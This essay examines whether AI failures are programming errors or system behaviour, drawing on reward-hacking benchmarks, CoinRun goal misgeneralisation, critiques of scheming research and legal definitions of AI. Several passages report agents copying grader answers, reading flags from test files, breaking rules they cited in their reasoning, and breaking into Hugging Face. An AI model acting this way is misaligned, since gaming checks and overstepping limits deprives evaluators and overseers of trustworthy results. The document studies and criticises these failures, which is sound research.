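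Developers' choices about training seem to affect how often a model exploits its tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution as well as possible shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log and list certain entries, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them in two steps.

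Two of the models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, shared an architecture and their initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a weakness in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. The models' later training differed in several respects, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. But people at DeepSeek chose all of those differences, which supports the bad-programming argument.

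Developers can say which of their choices contributed to a bad result, but often not which part to correct. An engineer who suspects that a constant in a rocket's software is wrong can compare it with the correct value. A single weight in a language model has no correct value. Reading a reward function also does not reveal which shortcuts a model will learn from it, so developers have to train the model and observe it to find out.

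### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct but the system learns a different aim, so improving the objective cannot help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) reports the standard demonstration, which uses a small video game.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward function specifies exactly what the researchers wanted. In every training level, they placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it competently. When they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

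The reward could not have prevented this because it never distinguished between the two aims. Suppose two equally skilful agents play 100,000 training levels in which the coin is always by the right-hand wall. One always heads for the coin and the other always heads for the wall. Both earn 10 points on every level they finish, so training favours neither. If the coin were elsewhere in 1 per cent of the levels, the second agent would miss 10 points on any of those 1,000 levels where it didn't run into the coin on its way, and training could begin to favour the first.

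Langosco and colleagues tested this by training more agents and varying how often the coin was in a random place. Agents ignored the coin less often when it had been moved more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that modest variation was enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

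A later method left the original training levels unchanged. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, but without reward information. The paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. It had an advantage over the original agent because it saw the changed levels before its final test. Developers using this method would need examples of the new conditions before the system met them.

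People chose the training levels as well as the reward, so someone could still blame the failure on bad programming. Requiring the coin's position to vary would have prevented it, and an engineer could call the lack of that rule a requirements error. This is a reasonable extension of "programming error", but the designer would then need to change the training levels, not the reward, which was already correct.

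The answer also relies on hindsight. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in the same place on purpose, so they knew which coincidence to remove. Without that knowledge, neither checking CoinRun's reward function nor testing the agent on more levels of the original kind would have revealed the problem. A language model's training data contain far more coincidences than anyone could list, and tests that resemble the training data will not expose them.

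### Can people repair them like bugs?

If a failure is a bug, fixing the bug should remove the failure and leave everything else working. Thaman's benchmark is good evidence that this can happen. He compared the ordinary test environment, which resembled common practice, with a hardened one in which agents could read fewer files and could not alter the parts that affected scoring. The hardened environment's scorer also checked each step and the answer format more strictly, and intermediate results varied at random.

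Hardening reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent. The share of tasks the models completed hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. A routine access restriction that put the grader's folder out of reach was enough to make o3 solve the log task honestly, which it had been able to do all along.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding or removing any shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 actions instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited weaknesses more often. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 per cent, a change too small to mean much by itself. Hardening therefore removes opportunities, but the tendency to use them can return when honest work takes more effort. Thaman expects hardening to have diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. The newest models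 he tested date from late 2025.

An easier fix is to add the missing requirement to the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 22 models and 23 hacking challenges from public competitions. As in ExploitGym, the agents, which had web search, had to break into a system and retrieve a flag. One set of instructions did not mention cheating. The standard warning told agents to exploit the actual weakness and not to look up the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

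| | No warning | Standard warning | Severe warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks on which the agent tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The first column overstates the misconduct because it includes agents that used a search tool they had been given, when nobody had told them not to use it for this purpose. A critic could fairly call that a requirements error by the people who wrote the instructions. Adding the requirement greatly reduced cheating, and honest success rose. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2 per cent of tasks without a warning and on none after the severe warning.

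The cheating that remained is harder to blame on a missing requirement. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions, yet eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. In seven cases, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. These agents departed from their specification, as a program with an implementation error does, but no programmer had written the behaviour that broke the rules. Someone who blames bad programming could best argue that the developers' training did not make the model follow instructions reliably enough.

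Some of the cheating also moved from the web to the test's own files. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 tasks to 25, while attempts to find the flag in the test's files rose from 15 tasks to 20. Seven models searched those files under the severe warning but never without a warning. These small counts are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. They work for a security company and recommend warnings as a first layer of protection, backed by restrictions on the environment.

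Once the hospital software's target had changed, the software did not look for a way around the new one. But an agent or training algorithm that searches for high scores keeps searching after a repair. When Peter Krcah closed one loophole in his jumping contest, he got creatures that exploited another. GenProg's tests also needed repeated correction.

If a test has five loopholes and an agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find at least one 83 per cent of the time. Closing one loophole lowers that to 76 per cent, and closing three still leaves it at 51 per cent. A developer who watched only the overall rate might think the first repair had failed, although it had closed its loophole completely. If the test had only one loophole, the same repair would have lowered the rate from 30 per cent to zero.

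Recent attempts to automate repairs have had mixed results. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which one AI model attacks a test's scorer and another repairs it. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, this reduced the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62 per cent to zero, even though the repairs had not been based on those exploits. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent. KernelBench tasks are much alike, so one repair can probably protect many of them, whereas Terminal Bench tasks vary.

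*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when asked to find ways of cheating, succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks from five collections, or 22 per cent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89. These figures show how common weaknesses in the tasks are, but not how often agents exploit them unprompted. The models often found several different exploits for one task, so the paper recommends searching again after every repair.

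An ordinary bug fix also needs a new test, but AI models, unlike most programs, get better at finding other bugs, so a repair has to hold against models that did not exist when it was made. The June experiments are fairly encouraging on this point. On KernelBench, repairs made with a weaker model as the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76 per cent to zero, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61 per cent to zero. On Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded 17 per cent of the time, down from 39.

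## Is it accurate to speak of the system's behaviour, aims and choices?

Someone who says that an AI agent chose to cheat makes three claims. The weakest is that the agent behaved in a certain way, which observers can check. A stronger claim is that it had an aim, and that knowing this aim helps predict what it will do. The strongest is that it chose, in a sense implying that it understood what it was doing or deserves blame for it. The first claim is true of OpenAI's boat, because anyone could watch it circle. Whether the boat aimed at points is debatable, and nobody supposes it understood that it was spoiling a race.

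### Behaviour, studied from outside

Engineers say that a bridge behaves badly in high winds without suggesting that it has plans. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a field of research that needs little more than this sense of "behaviour". Researchers in this field would study AI systems through observation and experiment, as biologists study animals, instead of asking only how well a system does its intended job. The paper applies the term "AI agents" to any algorithm that makes decisions, however simple, which would include Robodebt's averaging rule.

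The main reason given for studying a system's behaviour is that reading a program often doesn't reveal what it will do. A short program can define and train a model that is too complex for its own designers to interpret. Companies also keep much of their code and data secret, so outsiders may see only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers can still compare one system's behaviour under different conditions, or the behaviour of several systems under the same conditions. The studies of cheating by language models used both methods.

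Rahwan and colleagues organise the field around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. Facebook's engagement ranking shows how these questions apply to AI systems.

| Question | What it asks | Answer for Facebook's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour now? | A formula adds up predicted likes, comments and shares, and puts the highest totals first |
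| Development | How did this system acquire it? | Engineers trained the predictions on users' past responses and chose the weights |
| Function | What keeps the behaviour going? | It produces engagement, and sites that don't pursue engagement may lose out to those that do |
| Evolution | What earlier forms did it come from? | Developers reuse methods that worked in earlier systems, along with their assumptions |

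A full account of a bird's song explains both what the bird learned and how its species evolved. Similarly, most of the answers about Facebook's ranking mention decisions by engineers or companies, so calling something machine behaviour in this sense still includes the programmers' role.

Rahwan and colleagues state that studying machine behaviour doesn't imply that algorithms have independent agency or bear moral responsibility. But it is easy to slip into a stronger claim. According to SF Magazine's *Understanding Machine Behavior*, Rahwan wrote about "the rise of machines with agency" in a blog post the day before their paper appeared.

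### Aims as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it makes sense to speak of a system's aims. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, as we do when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Someone playing against a chess program cannot trace its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because doing so usually helps it win. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that having them involves nothing more.

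Very simple systems can easily meet this standard. We could say that a thermostat wants the hall to be at 20 degrees, or even that a rock stuck in a pipe wants to stop the water. The description of the thermostat correctly predicts that it will run the boiler when the hall is cold, but the rule "run the boiler below 20 degrees" predicts the same thing, so talk of wanting adds nothing.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter criterion that excludes the rock. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock may fit the pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

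Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and heading left gets it 30 per cent of the time. Somebody could then reverse the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts heading left, the cheese was probably its reason for heading right before. If it still heads right, it may just have a habit of turning that way.

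### The test on a thermostat, a debt rule and an AI agent

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater now cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on and make a cold room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

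Robodebt's averaging rule, taken by itself, also fails the test. If each wrong notice had started to cost the government ten times the sum it claimed, the software would still have divided incomes by the number of fortnights, because that calculation doesn't depend on what happens after a notice goes out. Only the officials who ran the scheme could have responded to the loss.

Whether a trained system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would adapt to a change in what their actions achieve only after retraining, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. Dennett's criterion can give a different answer, as it does for CoinRun. "It is heading for the right-hand wall" correctly predicted that the trained policy would often run past a coin that the researchers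 had moved. But if touching the wall had started to lose it points, the policy would presumably have kept running there, so it wouldn't be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Language models don't belong in the same class, even though their weights are usually fixed while people use them. A model reads about its situation as it works, and the same weights can produce different actions when it reads that an action will have a different effect. In Thaman's log task, o3 copied the grader's answers when it could reach them and searched the log when it couldn't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, so their behaviour followed the effect they expected even though they were wrong about it.

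Neither case is a controlled version of the test. In a controlled version, researchers would give an agent the same task and instructions twice and change only what the documentation says about the effect of copying an answer.

| Possible explanation of the copying | Copying passes | Copying fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent habitually reuses files it finds | It copies | It copies |
| The agent aims to pass | It copies | It does the work or looks for another shortcut |
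| The agent aims to do the task as intended | It does the work | It does the work |

Adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" is a different kind of experiment. It gives the agent more information about what the user wants without changing the effects of the agent's actions, so if the agent then behaves differently, this mainly shows that it follows instructions.

### Names that promise too much

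Researchers in AI have long worried about describing programs in words meant for people. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", because such names assume what the program was supposed to demonstrate. His advice, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), was to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. The 2021 paper adds that researchers now name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, which has led to headlines saying that computers read better than people.

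"Reward" is arguably a name of this kind too, because it suggests something that the agent receives and enjoys.

McDermott's advice is also useful for checking the cases in this debate. Charles Ofria's digital organisms seemed to hide their copying speed from his test. We lose nothing by saying instead that they stopped copying when they received certain inputs, and we avoid implying that they knew about the test. A similar description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave more out. It could accurately list that they edited records, looked for ways to swap the target programs and broke into a website, but it would not explain what connected these actions, or why agents that could already calculate the flags didn't just submit them. Saying that they were trying to get past the check they expected explains both. Talk of aims is therefore justified in this case, although the evidence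 for it comes largely from what the agents wrote.

### Lessons from research on apes

The most detailed recent criticism comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

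A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, systematically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's signing had no grammar. One of Nim's longest sequences, at 16 signs, only repeated a request for an orange.

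Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. They argue that much of it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describes its findings in language that the evidence doesn't support. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model.

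Following instructions would explain the results of many of the experiments. Researchers tell a model to pursue one goal at all costs, then reveal a conflicting goal or tell it to shut down. When its responses vary, they may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model told to recommend one dessert, but also informed that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Whether a model is resisting or following instructions matters in practice, because developers can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

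These criticisms apply less directly to specification gaming. Summerfield and colleagues cite the large literature on gaming as one reason to think that scheming is possible in theory. They also compare Nim's behaviour to reward hacking, because he may have learned that making the signs for things he wanted would bring them sooner. If so, he was still trying to get the orange, even though he wasn't using grammar. A reader can therefore reject the grander claims about a system and still accept a modest one about what it is trying to get.

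Some later studies of gaming also avoid these weaknesses. For example, Roth and colleagues detected cheating automatically, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used control versions. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating even after a severe warning, which is hard to explain as following instructions because the instructions ruled it out. It could still resemble the dessert example if an agent couldn't solve a challenge honestly, because its instructions to find the flag and not to cheat would then conflict. The objection to contrived scenarios also applies to CheatBench, where honest work could not succeed in several categories.

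The critics accept that words for mental states can be part of a reasonable description if the evidence supports them. A system that makes a false statement is deceptive, for example, only if it also keeps an accurate representation of the truth while it misleads somebody. Similarly, a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and observers cannot tell which from one call. They need to know whether it keeps happening, and the answer will affect what they expect from the next close call.

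### Does talk of aims hide the people responsible?

Another complaint is that a sentence like "The agents broke into Hugging Face" is true but doesn't mention OpenAI. Salvaggio makes this complaint in the title of an essay on models that supposedly go rogue. Critics worry that if the public hears only about what the agents wanted, it will forget to ask who removed their safeguards and who restarted the tests.

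It is reasonable to worry that talk of a system's behaviour hides the people responsible, especially in headlines, but talk of programming errors can hide them too. Calling Robodebt a computer error would conceal the officials who kept using averaging after they had advice that it was unlawful. The blog post that blamed a misplaced priority for the drone's imaginary attack did not identify who had set that priority. Saying who made which decision would fix the problem in both cases.

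Rahwan and colleagues reply by comparing AI systems to dogs. If a dog bites someone, its owner is held responsible, but studying how dogs behave still helps to predict bites. Some critics also say that treating AI systems as agents draws attention away from their training data. Rahwan and colleagues agree that no behaviour can be fully separated from the data behind it, and say researchers should therefore test how behaviour varies across environments.

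A record of a system's behaviour can also strengthen the case against the people in charge. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the shared service before July, and without a description of that misuse, the decision to restart the tests would be much harder to criticise.

### What "chose" would add

A system can pass the causal test without understanding anything as a person does. Kenton and colleagues put words such as "knew" in quotation marks, and their examples of agents include a company, which has no single mind. A language-model agent can choose in this limited sense. It takes one of several available actions because of the effect it expects, and would take another if it expected a different effect.

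In ordinary speech, the word often implies more, including an understanding that others would object. Current models' written reasoning and their attempts to conceal what they have done provide some evidence that they recognise when an action is unwanted. This is enough to show that they differ from Ofria's organisms in some respects, but not that there is a stable character behind the reasoning.

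Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an accomplished actor who can improvise as a gangster. We can learn little from the performance about what the actor believes or how the actor will behave in a different play. This is a good reason not to infer a model's lasting desires from one staged scenario. The comparison is less reassuring when an agent has real tools, because its actions have real effects even if it is playing a role. The agents in July took private code from a real company, and Hugging Face needed to know what would prompt them to do so again, even if they were playing a role.

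These experiments can show whether an agent adapts to what it expects or whether it recognises a rule, but not whether this is enough to make it blameworthy for breaking one.

### Two descriptions of one event

In many cases, "programming error" and "behaviour" describe the same event at different levels. For example, someone left the grader's answers where o3 could read them, and the model found the file and copied it. A full explanation needs both facts, because the error made copying possible and the model's behaviour produced the wrong result in that run.

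The descriptions conflict when people use them to make predictions. For example, OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July. If the service was the whole problem, the repair should have solved it. If the problem was also that agents with impossible tasks were looking for help, one could expect them to look for another route, and they soon found one.

Asking what the agents were trying to do made it possible to predict that most of the trouble would start with the impossible tasks, and it suggested the easy repair of removing them. A cautious security engineer might have expected such trouble from any untrusted program without mentioning aims, but that general caution would not have singled out those tasks.

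Assuming an aim where there is none can be just as misleading. Somebody who thought Robodebt's software was trying to raise money would have expected it to find a new way of inventing debts once averaging stopped, and would have mistakenly watched the software instead of the officials.

For language-model agents, both descriptions explain some of the evidence. A fault in the environment would explain why Thaman's access restrictions worked, and a search for an easier way to pass would explain why longer tasks brought more exploits. Developers can test which description fits a particular failure by closing the loophole and rerunning the same model on the same task. If the model now does the work, the repair was sufficient. If it reaches the same result by a different shortcut, they need to look beyond the new loophole to the model's training or what the task demands.

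## Does it matter whether the system counts as intelligent?

One can reject the idea of AI misbehaviour by denying that the systems are intelligent. On this view, a program that drives a boat in circles or treats a yearly average as a fortnightly wage is a stupid program, and we learn nothing about AI from its failures. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends a general form of this view with a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a computing machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The essay argues that computers do only what people know how to order, and that they keep doing things that look like thinking because people have learned to order more.

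Lovelace's remark fits Robodebt, since the officials knew which calculation they had ordered, but it explains less about OpenAI's boat. The engineers ordered a training algorithm to raise a score, and it did, but nobody had ordered or foreseen the circling. Norbert Wiener's checkers example raises the same difficulty. Whether such a program is intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means, and people change the meaning as machines improve.

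### The AI effect and the AI label

Once a computer can do something, many people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now called the AI effect. In a sentence usually credited to her and reprinted by Daring Fireball (2016), critics respond to each new achievement, such as playing good checkers, with "That's not thinking". Critics objected again after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, saying it had relied on brute force.

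People often sum up the effect as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his *CV*, Tesler gives his actual words, from around 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about what the field of AI gets credit for, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. McCorduck likewise thought the dispute was mainly about the social rather than the scientific definition of thinking.

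It is sometimes reasonable to stop calling a system intelligent, because a working chess program can show that chess requires less intelligence than we had thought. But anyone who dismisses a machine's successes as mere computation and its failures as stupidity has decided that it isn't intelligent before looking at what it did.

Companies, by contrast, have a reason to use the word too broadly. In his lecture slides *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan says they "slap the 'AI' label" on whatever they are selling. His main evidence is a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict outcomes for families in a long-running study, using 13,000 pieces of information about each family. The best models did hardly better than a linear regression with four variables, a method about a hundred years old.

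His slides also compare COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with a formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of previous offences. COMPAS used 137 pieces of information and was right 65 per cent of the time. The formula was right 67 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Both predicted a proxy for reoffending, because the data record who was arrested again, not who committed another crime.

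Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, compare using the word "AI" to living in a world where the only word for any form of transport is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Bender (2026) similarly complains that "AI" still covers unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to recommendation systems, and lacks a precise definition. People arguing over whether Robodebt was an "AI failure" can easily mean different things by "AI" without noticing.

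### Two definitions of intelligence

Researchers have tried to define intelligence without reference to humans or to any particular technology. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions and, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), reduced them to one sentence. Intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

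Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits and a maximum reward of 1 in each. An agent that is perfect in the simplest and useless in the others scores 0.125, the weight of that environment (2⁻³). An agent that earns half the reward in the simplest and all of it in the other two scores about 0.095, so it counts as less intelligent even though it earns rewards in more environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments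 but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to set the weights.

Nobody can calculate K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The measure also has no cut-off between intelligent and unintelligent systems, since it runs from the simplest reactive agents to theoretically perfect ones. In principle, we could use it to judge whether one system is more intelligent than another, but not whether either is intelligent.

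François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from that experience. Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, so two programs can be equally skilled but not equally intelligent. If both start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, considered it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add limits on resources to the definition of intelligence.

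*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of general AI based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. It also warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow. His ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, but they may only measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

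### Why a clever loophole can look like stupidity

Neither definition depends on what the designers intended. Legg and Hutter define the goal as whatever the environment rewards, so the circling boat was pursuing its goal even though it failed to race, and it did so better than the human players it outscored. Success in one game is only weak evidence of general intelligence, though. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out that intelligence isn't the ability to deal with a single fixed and known environment.

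Under Chollet's definition, whether exploiting a loophole shows intelligence depends on how the system found it. GenProg deleted the file of correct answers after trying random edits, which involved hardly any learning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out within hours how to calculate flags without attacking the targets. If nothing had prepared them for that particular trick, they solved a new problem quickly, and a person who did the same would seem clever.

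Calling a system stupid because it did not do what its designers wanted confuses how well it meets the objective as written with how much of the intended outcome it delivers. A good loophole raises the first but leaves the second low. This gap does not show whether the system could have done the intended work. In Thaman's log task, for example, OpenAI's o3 could have done it.

One could answer that real intelligence includes understanding what people mean. We would not call a decorator clever for painting over the light switches because the contract didn't forbid it. That argument is fair for the boat, which had no information about its designers' wishes except the score. It is less convincing for o3, which could tell METR, when asked, that its solution was not what the user had intended. More understanding might not fix a model that can recognise the intention and still act against it.

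### Legal definitions of an AI system

Legislators need to decide what a law covers, and they have mostly avoided defining intelligence. In November 2023 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, approved a revised definition of an AI system. It describes a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it ...", such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Systems may differ in their autonomy and in whether they adapt after deployment.

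Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words. The European Commission issued guidelines on them in February 2025, and the formal text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dates from 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will update the guidelines as new cases arise.

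Under the guidelines, whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on whether it "infers", which refers mainly to how people build it. Machine learning qualifies because the system derives a model from data, and so do some older methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people does not qualify. The definition does not require a system to keep learning after deployment or to be good at its task.

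The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help a department do its work. Under the Act's recitals, the two may differ, and this difference makes specification gaming possible. An objective can also be implicit, so that people have to deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. A program can therefore have an objective under European law without anyone deciding whether it has a mind.

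These guidelines seem to reflect the AI effect. Their passage on optimisation methods treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. They also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, which is roughly how Deep Blue played. It is hard to see why, since they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system.

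### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to a debt-averaging rule like Robodebt's, a linear regression that predicts medical costs, a self-driving car and a language-model agent. The entries under Legg and Hutter and under Chollet are rough judgements, because neither definition gives a practical way to score such systems.

| System | Legg and Hutter: does it achieve goals widely? | Chollet: does it learn new skills efficiently? | OECD: is it an AI system? | AI Act and guidelines: is it an AI system? |
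| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt-averaging rule | Hardly at all. It does one calculation | No. It learns nothing | Probably not. People wrote the whole rule | No. It follows a fixed rule |
| Cost regression | Hardly at all. It makes one kind of prediction | Very little. It fits one task and stops | Probably. It derives a formula from data | Disputed |
| Self-driving car | To some extent. It meets varied situations but has one job | Unclear. Good driving may reflect long training | Yes | Yes |
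| Language-model agent | More than the others. It handles many kinds of task | Disputed. It picks up some tasks quickly, but after vast training | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ most on the regression and the agent. Fitting a regression means choosing the numbers in a formula so that it matches past data as closely as possible. Suppose the resulting formula predicts $1,000, plus $900 for each chronic illness, plus half of last year's spending. A patient with four chronic illnesses and $3,000 of spending gets a prediction of $6,100. An equally ill patient who spent only $1,000, perhaps because she had trouble getting to a doctor, gets a prediction of $5,100 and is placed lower on the list.

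It is unclear whether that formula is an AI system under European law. The guidelines include supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, as this regression does from patients whose costs are known. But they exclude systems that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", which could mean regression itself or only systems that speed it up. They also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could match, though their examples, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are simpler than a regression.

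Read literally, that last exclusion could exempt a complex model because it performs poorly. If a four-variable regression counts as a basic rule, the elaborate models in Narayanan's example come close to falling outside the law, because they predict only slightly better than the regression. A company could market such a model as AI and then argue to a regulator that it is not AI. A court might well reject that argument, since the guidelines say that authorities should assess each system's own design and not apply the definition mechanically.

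### What follows in law

An EU government that copied Robodebt's averaging rule would probably have no duties under the AI Act, however many false debts the rule produced. If it instead used machine learning to decide whose benefits to reclaim, it would be using an AI system for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, they would cover the learned model even if it made fewer mistakes than the rule.

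There is a case for not counting fixed rules as AI. Anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it and work out why it is wrong, while even the designers of a learned model may struggle to explain it. Other laws also cover fixed rules. The Australian courts did not need a definition of AI to deal with Robodebt, because the scheme had no basis in welfare law. But a government that checked only its "AI" for harmful objectives would miss systems like Robodebt.

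Meeting the Act's definition of an AI system often changes little. According to the guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems will have no obligations under the Act, which mainly covers prohibited practices, high-risk uses and some transparency duties. Self-driving cars are clearly AI systems, but the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for cars to the EU's separate vehicle rules. Language-model agents also meet the definition, and the Act has further rules for the general-purpose models that many of them run on.

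### Harm without intelligence

The averaging rule shows that a system doesn't need to be intelligent to cause this kind of harm. It caused a great deal because it had a badly chosen objective, ran automatically on hundreds of thousands of people and was authorised to issue demands for their money. If its result had only prompted an official to look up the person's fortnightly wages, the same calculation would mostly have wasted staff time.

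Authority was just as important in a case that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A system used under Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for people over 65, estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. After 17 days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying for her care. The wrong estimate hurt her because somebody had tied the payments to it.

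The one exploiting a loophole may be a person rather than the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a plan to give kidney transplants to the people an AI system predicted would live longest afterwards. Patients with kidney trouble would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant. The people developing the plan, who included patients and doctors, noticed the problem and dropped the plan. The patients would have been the ones seeking a high score, and the software could have been as simple as a formula.

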